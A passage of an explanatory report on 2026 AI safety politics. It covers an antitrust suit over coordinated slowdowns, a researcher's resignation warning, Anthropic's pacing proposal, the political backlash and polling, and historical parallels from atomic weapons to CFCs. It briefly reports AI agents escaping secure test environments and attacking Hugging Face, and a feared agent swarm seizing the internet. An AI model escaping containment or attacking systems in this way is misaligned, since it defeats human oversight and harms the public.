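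To win, the plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. The Supreme Court has held that competitors do not break the law merely by behaving alike, and four executives who praise the same idea may each decide separately what to do about it. In his reply, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs can read this as a promise to go ahead with the slowdown, and OpenAI can read it as a promise to improve its own safety work.

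If the court does find an agreement, good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The justices replied that antitrust law does not let competitors defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that they should take such arguments to Congress.

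Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But officials and critics were suspicious of the request itself. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

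By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one. The scope matters because letting companies compare test results would give them little power over the market, while letting them agree on when to release new models could give them a great deal.

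Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, but they also propose a way to organise safety talks until Washington provides leadership. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing antitrust law already lets competitors cooperate on safety, or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. Guidance would reduce the uncertainty, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or judges.

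The court does not appear to have ruled on the subscribers' suit by early December 2026. Until it does, companies that want to slow down together can ask for an exemption and be accused of trying to keep out competitors, or go ahead without one and risk being sued. A company can still stop without anyone's agreement, but its competitors remain free to carry on. OpenAI did this in late September, Fortune reported, when it paused training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

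## September 2026: a widely read warning and the campaign against it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning on X (formerly Twitter) ten days before subscribers sued the AI companies. Journalists, pollsters and campaigners recorded the reaction almost day by day, so readers can trace the warning from the first post to its effects on opinion and policy.

### The resignation, 8 September

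Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

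Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his most alarming claim, that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives chose milder words with the press than in private.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules, though the headline of Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) might suggest that he had exposed wrongdoing. He said in the interview that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

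He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just criticised that company too.

Two senior colleagues soon backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

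The computer scientist Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation, and the title of his essay accuses Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people. The accusation is unfair to Hubinger, who was describing a danger he wants to prevent. But people who think their employer's product has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone owe the public an explanation for staying.

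Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day and 173 million by 25 September. X counts a view whenever it displays a post, so the number of people who read the whole thread may be much lower. Still, Mrinank Sharma's similar resignation from Anthropic in February drew only about 1 million views in two days, according to Lichtenberg. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of the post. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

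### Amodei's essay, 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He did not give Coxon's post as a reason. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

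The essay proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside experts access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and named METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, as an example of a suitable evaluator.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
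- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them.

Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that researchers now had plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He accepted Coxon's premises about capability, timing and danger, and chose a remedy that let Anthropic keep building.

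It is hard to say how much Coxon contributed to this. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in favour of a slower pace two days before Coxon resigned. The resignation may have affected the timing of Amodei's publication more than his views.

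Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI had told reporters that it was training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Training it was compatible with supporting a coordinated slowdown, since a company can want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone, but readers had reason to wait and see what the companies did.

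### "Psyop" and "hoax"

The campaign began before Amodei's essay appeared. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, hosts the *All-In* podcast with other technology investors. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), they suggested in the week of the resignation that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI.

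Sacks also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a supposed network of wealthy donors and the groups they fund. He had been using that phrase since at least November 2025, when Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Sacks attributed public distrust of AI to a $1 billion plot by this network. Sacks was therefore reusing an accusation he had made before Coxon resigned.

On Monday 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). That day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during Huang's on-stage interview at the podcast's conference, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots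 will not be taking over".

Trump grouped the warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. His supporters already had opinions about those subjects, so even someone who knew nothing about AI could tell that the president rejected the warnings and that Democrats were supposed to believe them.

The administration then attacked effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find how money and time can do the most good. Its supporters first focused on causes such as malaria and farm animals, and some later took up the danger from AI. A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian"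 ideology. The movement was easy to attack because its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone to prison for fraud.

The accusation has some basis. The movement paid for much of the work on AI safety and had deep ties to Anthropic's early staff and funders, although Scribner notes that Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist. But we can't tell whether a warning is true from who pays for it.

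The critics' accusations also conflict. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Others accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting regulation to entrench their power. The same rules are unlikely to both bankrupt these companies and entrench them. The accusations can still reinforce each other politically, because someone who believes either one will distrust the warning.

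### Who took part in the backlash

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is the most detailed account of these attacks. Tyler Johnston is an opponent of the people who made them, and founded the Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and to identify dozens of accounts that promoted the case against AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law could take the place of new regulation.

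Versions of all nine had circulated before, but each became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Amodei's essay probably added to this backlash, and Johnston thinks it explains the sudden interest in METR, which few people outside the field had heard of.

Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts that overlapped with the industry, its political groups and the White House. They included:

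- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, political groups affiliated with the industry
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors
- Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, which pays for some of the industry's political work
- the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House and to Innovation Council Action
- the White House itself, which reposted the slogan about Americanism

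Critics without known ties to the industry also posted heavily. Johnston names Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and, on the left, Jim Stewartson, who dismisses the fears as industry hype.

We can't tell from Johnston's figures what share of all the criticism came from the industry. He looked for accounts that were pushing the attacks, so he was likely to find the busiest ones, and people with a professional interest in AI policy tend to post the most. Thousands of people who each posted one sceptical remark would barely appear. He also did not count posts by groups that promote the warnings, although he acknowledges that many of these groups are well funded.

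A sudden rise in similar posts doesn't prove coordination either, because everyone was reacting to the same news, and people who follow one another repeat one another's phrases without being told to. Payment records or shared drafts would be better evidence. But Johnston is right about the narrower point that many of the people who accused AI safety groups of running a funded influence campaign belonged to or worked with such campaigns themselves.

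He also counts the argument about liability law as a line of attack, but it is a policy argument that people can debate without mentioning anyone's donors. If courts already make companies pay for the damage their AI does, the companies have a reason to be careful without a new regulator. The usual reply is that nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

### Better arguments against Amodei's plan

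Some critics of the essay wanted more restraint on the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made serious harm more likely, and denied that anything about the future of AI was inevitable. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when led by the company that was winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was telling investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current positions would benefit the one in front.

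Amodei's plan partly answers this objection, because the evaluators would come from outside and governments would help with the second step. But a company that chooses its own evaluators can choose friendly ones, and Amodei had proposed both the plan and an example of who might check it. Karpf's argument would apply even if Amodei were sincere and could not see how the plan favoured his own company.

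Trump's main practical objection was that China would overtake the United States. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead, but his second step would restrain only companies in democratic countries. Unless those countries also slowed China down, every month of delay would shorten their lead by up to a month. Amodei could reply that safety is worth giving up part of a lead, but that depends on how dangerous AI is, a judgement Trump avoided by using the word "hoax".

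### What the public thought before and after

The polls suggest a smaller change in public opinion than the sudden shift that news coverage in September could imply, partly because so many people were already worried.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In YouGov (2023), a survey of 20,810 adults that April, 46% were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The polls asked different questions, so the 27-point difference does not measure a change in opinion. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than the claim that AI would end the human race.

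A question that Quinnipiac had also asked in March gives a better comparison. In September 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from six months earlier, despite the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's thread and the president's reply in between. But the question was about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of superintelligence while still finding a chatbot useful at work.

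Polls on the speed of AI development are just as hard to compare. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. In September, about half said so in a poll of registered voters for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a Democrat whom the industry had campaigned against. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said so in an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Because the three organisations asked different groups of people, these figures don't show that concern fell and then recovered. In all three polls, many more people wanted AI to slow down than to speed up.

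When YouGov repeated its 2023 question about the end of humanity, the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44% (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). This is the clearest evidence that fear of extinction has grown, but more than three years passed between the two surveys, so the rise can't all be attributed to the events of September. After the week's warnings, YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

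Support for restraint was high by the end of the month. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options on pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Yet even after weeks of news about rogue agents, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and only 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm by themselves, the danger Coxon had warned about.

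Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. That could weaken any warning from Amodei or Altman, but it also gives people a reason to want outside standards.

Many people had long been concerned about AI, but few considered it a top priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that the issue's salience rose more in one week of September than in the previous year.

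Even so, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in the poll for Bores's group. Both findings can be true. If, hypothetically, the share of voters who put AI first doubled from 2% to 4% in a week, that would be a remarkable rise, but AI would still be far behind prices and health care.

### Elite cues and the party gap

The president's posts meant Republicans might stop worrying because he told them to. Political scientists call this kind of signal, from a leader people trust about which side of an issue is theirs, an elite cue. Following a cue can be sensible, since few voters have time to study AI and a leader who shares their values may have studied it for them.

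In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge either a generous or a strict welfare programme. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the programme, they followed their party, whatever the programme contained, but still believed they had judged it on its details.

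Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested a cue from Trump himself in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at different times, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either to him. On average, Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard he held. The effect was strongest among people who approved of him and those who knew least about politics.

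Outside an experiment, though, people who know little about politics may never hear the cue. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that the public tends to follow the leaders of both parties when they agree, and that when the leaders divide, the most attentive supporters of each party divide first. If he is right, a split over AI should appear first among people who follow the news closely and reach everyone else later, if the leaders keep repeating their positions.

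Before September, polls had already found some difference between the parties. In March, YouGov found Democrats nine points more likely than Republicans to fear that some technology would end the human race. In July, however, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no partisan difference in the share who thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters that began the day after the president's posts, found that most Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation. Later that week, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

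| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| YouGov, May | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
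| YouGov, 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

The questions differ too much to show that a cue caused the jump from one point to 24. The Wisconsin figure includes everyone from mildly to extremely worried, whereas the last row counts only the most worried. Two parties can agree almost completely that a risk exists and still disagree about how serious it is, so they could have been far apart on its seriousness in July as well.

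The timing also suggests that the president's posts don't fully explain the gap between liberals and conservatives. By 15 September, the day after he posted, YouGov had already published its finding that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives feared the end of humanity, so it probably did most of the interviews before the posts. Conservatives' views had hardly changed since 2023, and the gap came from liberals becoming more afraid. Trump's earlier enthusiasm for AI may have contributed, since people can also reject a view because a leader they dislike holds it.

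Attitudes to some companies had also been dividing along party lines. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. The gap for Anthropic was only one point, a few months after it had quarrelled with the administration.

Republicans did not closely follow the president's lead on AI in mid-September. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of them approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure. It also found that 28% thought he put safety ahead of innovation. Some of his supporters had evidently not heard his position, or had assumed that he agreed with them.

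They were also hearing other cues. Cruz had called the risk frightening, Musk had supported Amodei's plan, and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, had moved over the summer to restrict data centres. Cues have more effect when a party's leaders agree, so the president's view could have more influence than it did in September if the other Republicans fall silent or change sides.

To find out whether it has, a pollster would need to interview the same people repeatedly. Gabriel Lenz used such surveys to study other issues in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) and found that people often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policies. A simpler test would be to show the "hoax" posts to half of a random sample of Republicans and compare their views with the other half's.

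### From October to December

By early October the president had not persuaded the wider public. In the Associated Press poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that people in both parties were concerned about the pace of its development. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, the president's main reason for not slowing down.

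The warning had not given Democrats or Republicans an advantage, since few people thought either party would handle AI better than the other. A politician who took up Coxon's cause therefore could not count on winning votes for it.

In September Amodei asked for coordination and left much of the law to others. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. By December none of the main proposals in Congress had become law, and the antitrust suit still put any private agreement to slow down at legal risk.

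The administration's policy had changed more than its language, since it now required the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors. Coxon's warning may have contributed, but the administration had begun to change course in April, after the announcement of Mythos. The requirement is weaker than Amodei's first step because an auditor can leave after an inspection, whereas an embedded evaluator would be present while the company trained its next model.

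## What happened to earlier warnings about technology

Nobody knows yet what Coxon's warning will lead to. But historians have had decades to study the results of earlier warnings about atomic bombs, cigarettes and damage to the ozone layer, often with access to private papers. For each warning, they can ask who took it up, which parts those people kept, what followed, and whether the warning caused it.

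### The atomic bomb: one physicist, two warnings

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd feared that German scientists would build an atomic bomb. He thought President Franklin Roosevelt would ignore a letter from someone little known, so he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign one, according to *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*. They warned that a single bomb, carried in by boat, might destroy a whole port and some of the land around it. They asked the government to keep in touch with physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help speed up experiments.

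Roosevelt accepted both the danger and the remedy described in the letter that Szilárd helped write and Einstein signed, and he set up a committee on uranium in October 1939. Szilárd wanted the United States to work on a bomb before Germany had one, so this was not co-optation. The letter's link to the bomb itself is weaker. The committee moved slowly, and in March 1940 Einstein wrote again, mentioning that Szilárd would publish his work on chain reactions unless someone held it back. The American effort became large only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. They would probably have reached the same conclusion even if Einstein had never written.

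Germany never came close to building a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger." In the Nuclear Museum's version, he said he would have done nothing for the bomb. Fear of a German bomb had started a race, though Germany was barely pursuing one. When OpenAI's founders hurried to beat Google, they also risked starting a race with a rival that was barely competing.

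By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Szilárd was trying to prevent the bomb's use. He and six other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, signed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that the United States should demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, and that the country could not keep the technology secret for long (Wellerstein, 2012). They thought that only international control could stop an arms race (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

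Within days, a panel of four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, considered the Franck committee's argument and rejected it, saying they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilárd then collected about 70 signatures for a petition to President Truman. It went slowly through army channels, and neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

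Szilárd was a credible expert both times, but in 1939 he asked for a little money to investigate a weapon the government might want, while in 1945 he asked the government to hold back a weapon that had cost about $2 billion, in the middle of a war. Einstein had also signed the first letter, and a friend of Roosevelt's delivered it, so the two cases don't show that governments listen only to warnings that let them build something.

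### The nuclear freeze and "Star Wars"

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *The SDI* (Santese, 2023) describes this "freeze" as deliberately moderate. Both countries would stop together, and Forsberg thought each could use existing means to check that the other had stopped. She wanted the support of "middle-of-the-road citizens" as well as peace activists.

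She got it, helped by President Reagan's military build-up and his remark that a limited nuclear war was possible. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York for a freeze. That November the freeze won in almost every state that held a referendum on it. By the campaign's own count, 11.6 million people voted for it and 7.9 million against.

The White House had started planning its response that spring. Officials formed a group to convince worried Americans that the president's policies were the best way to prevent a nuclear war. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes memos from the Reagan Library. In one, the presidential aide James Cicconi argued that unless the administration adopted "freeze language", it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement". The memo is direct evidence of a motive that historians usually have to infer. Another aide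 advised against deriding the movement's supporters, since their beliefs might have strong moral roots.

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House of Representatives began debating a freeze resolution, Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He proposed research on a missile shield, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars" as journalists called it. The Center for History and New Media describes the proposal as the "surprise ending" to a speech for a larger defence budget. Reagan had kept the freeze movement's fear of nuclear war and its hope of ending the threat, but his remedy was a new military programme.

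Some supporters of SDI wanted it to counter the nuclear freeze movement. The physicist Edward Teller told Reagan in July 1982 that missile defence would be "a uniquely effective reply" to people who wanted a freeze. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* reports that Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, worried that the movement was gaining ground in Congress. In a memoir excerpted by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, George Shultz, then secretary of state, treated SDI as Reagan's own vision but also called it a potent argument against the movement.

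But the idea of missile defence was older than the freeze movement. *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989) begins with British attempts to stop German rockets in 1944. A private panel urged Reagan to pursue missile defence in January 1982, two months before senators introduced the freeze resolution. The administration also needed a way out of a deadlock over the MX, a large new missile. Four administrations had considered more than 30 ways of basing it, and Congress had just delayed its funding again. *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (Bateman, 2023) adds that both superpowers had been making more military use of space since the 1970s.

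Baucom was the SDI organisation's official historian and may have preferred a strategic explanation to a political one, while Maar set out to show that the freeze movement mattered. Their accounts still fit together fairly well, because a government can want a programme for one reason and choose when and how to announce it for another. The older plans explain why missile defence was available as an option, and the memos of 1982 help to explain why Reagan presented it in language so close to the movement's. Santese calls it "plausible" that Reagan was trying to co-opt the movement, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

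Activists found it hard to organise protests against SDI because it was a research project. Gallup asked its last question about a nuclear freeze in September 1984, and pollsters asked about SDI instead. Reagan won 49 states that November. The movement also declined for other reasons. Politicians had weakened the freeze resolution before the House passed it in May 1983, and Congress authorised money for the MX missile the following week. That September, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which made Americans less willing to trust it.

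In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. George H. W. Bush later credited this to ignoring "the nuclear freeze crowd". Wittner disputes this in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, noting that former Soviet leaders denied that American strength had overawed them. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, he writes that public protest was already affecting the administration's policy on missiles in Europe in early 1981. Bateman found that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) hindered arms control. At their 1986 summit in Iceland, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons but left without a deal because Reagan would not limit SDI. The 1987 treaty became possible when Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to SDI. The freeze movement had lost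 its proposal and some of its language, but part of what it wanted still happened.

### Nanotechnology: keeping the word and dropping the warning

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Salon (2003) describes a world where everything from furniture to freeways would grow out of basic elements, without mining or oil drilling. Drexler also warned that self-copying assemblers might spread out of control, and that a hostile government might use them for conquest. He thought a ban would fail and wanted democracies to develop the technology first, along with defences against its misuse.

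The book drew at least one important scientist into nanotechnology. Richard Smalley, a chemist who became the leading spokesman for American nanotechnology, acknowledged that the book had caused his active interest in the field, according to Engineering & Science (2005). The magazine also credits the book with leading to Smalley's Nobel Prize, but that can't be right, because the prize was for a discovery made in 1985, a year before the book came out.

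The United States created the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. *Will Small be Beautiful* (McCray, 2005) examines its history. The government put billions of dollars into the initiative, and most of the scientists it funded worked on very small materials and devices, not on assemblers. Yet The New Atlantis (2004) argues that politicians in Washington believed they were investing in Drexler's vision, and might have been less interested in products such as stain-resistant trousers.

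Drexler's fears then became a problem for the people receiving the funding. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist, published an article in *Wired* about the dangers of nanotechnology and other new fields. The next year Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible because they would need "magic fingers" to put every atom in place. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says Smalley was trying to protect government funding. He may also simply have thought the chemistry would not work.

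Drexler and Smalley debated molecular assemblers in print in 2003. In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler replied that assemblers, like enzymes, didn't need the "fingers" Smalley said they would, and accused him of attacking a straw man. Smalley accused Drexler and his supporters of scaring children. Smalley's side won the funding, and according to a later post in The New Atlantis, no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even for the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had recommended in 2006.

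The scientists who received funding kept the word "nanotechnology" and much of the excitement around it, but dismissed the danger by denying that the dangerous machine could exist. It is less clear whether they took the word from Drexler. A Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, had used it in 1974, and it fits any work at the nanometre scale, just as "safety" fits work on harmful chatbots. New microscopes that could show single atoms would have attracted money to the field even without Drexler. There is good evidence that he influenced Smalley, but not that he influenced the budget.

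### The al-Qaeda memo of 1999

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to its military commander about chemical and biological weapons. He said the group had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern, according to an excerpt in a book by the journalist Peter Bergen. The letter was on a computer that another journalist, Alan Cullison, bought in Kabul in 2001. Thieves had stolen the computer from al-Qaeda's office the night before the city fell, ArtsJournal (2004) reports.

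This is unusually direct evidence that a warning about a weapon can interest someone who wants to use it. Zawahiri was writing privately, at the time, and had no reason to flatter or blame the Western officials and experts who had spoken about the danger. He agreed with them that the weapons were powerful but had no interest in the better defence they recommended.

This evidence comes from only one letter, and Zawahiri may have exaggerated the group's ignorance to persuade a colleague that it needed to catch up. He could also have heard of such weapons from the news, since a Japanese sect had released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Being interested in a weapon is far from having one, and al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack. Public concern also led governments to prepare for one, so the letter isn't enough to establish whether the warnings did more harm than good.

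### Cigarettes: a remedy that companies could sell

In the early 1950s researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, and popular magazines spread the news. Many smokers accepted the danger but switched brands instead of quitting. Filter cigarettes made up 1.4% of American sales in 1952 and more than 40% by the end of the decade, according to *Illusion of filtration*.

Tobacco companies encouraged the switch, at first with explicit health claims. The filter in one brand, Kent, contained asbestos, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society. The companies also studied the fears their marketing appealed to. The National Cancer Institute (2001) quotes 1967 research for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson that described men who smoked filters as apprehensive people who "think about death".

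"Light" and "low tar" brands came next. Many had tiny holes in the filter that let in air, so a testing machine measured less tar. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or inhaled more deeply, so they took in much more tar than the machine measured. A review for the National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that 50 years of changes to cigarettes had not benefited public health.

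Lawsuits have made millions of the tobacco companies' documents public, so historians can be surer of the companies' motives than of Reagan's or Smalley's. But the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute also believed in a safer cigarette, and promoted a "less hazardous" one during the 1970s. Some studies since the 1960s have found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered cigarettes, which made the idea reasonable for a time.

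The warnings about smoking worked in the long run. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12% did in 2022. Someone judging the campaign in 1960 would have seen only that it had helped companies sell filtered cigarettes.

### Two warnings that led to restraint

**Asilomar.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards. Many protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions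 for experiments judged riskier.

The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research gave up little. The pause lasted seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them relied on government grants. No company was yet selling products made with the technique. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study that looks for lessons about AI, asks how easy it was for scientists to delay their research. It seems to have been easier than it would be for a company with investors. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, describe the meeting as the start of an exceptional era for science, but they had organised it. The accidents the scientists feared have not happened, and nobody can tell whether the precautions prevented them or were never needed.

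In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) examines the response of DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. The company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it lobbied for delay, saying that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

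Shoppers reacted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. The United States then banned most CFC sprays, but interest faded in the early 1980s, when scientists lowered their estimates of the damage. DuPont stopped paying for research on alternatives. In 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the image of a "hole" alarmed people in a way that a slow decline had not. DuPont's own scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would do serious damage, and in September the company publicly supported international limits.

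Maxwell and Briscoe think profit was a major reason DuPont supported limits on CFCs. DuPont made little money on its main CFCs, and the alternatives would sell for five to ten times as much. Nobody would buy the alternatives while CFCs were legal, so the company needed a rule to create a market for them. In Yandle's terms, DuPont was a bootlegger, and this time the Baptists got what they wanted. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut CFCs by half over roughly a decade, and later turned the cut into a ban. Within ten years production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%.

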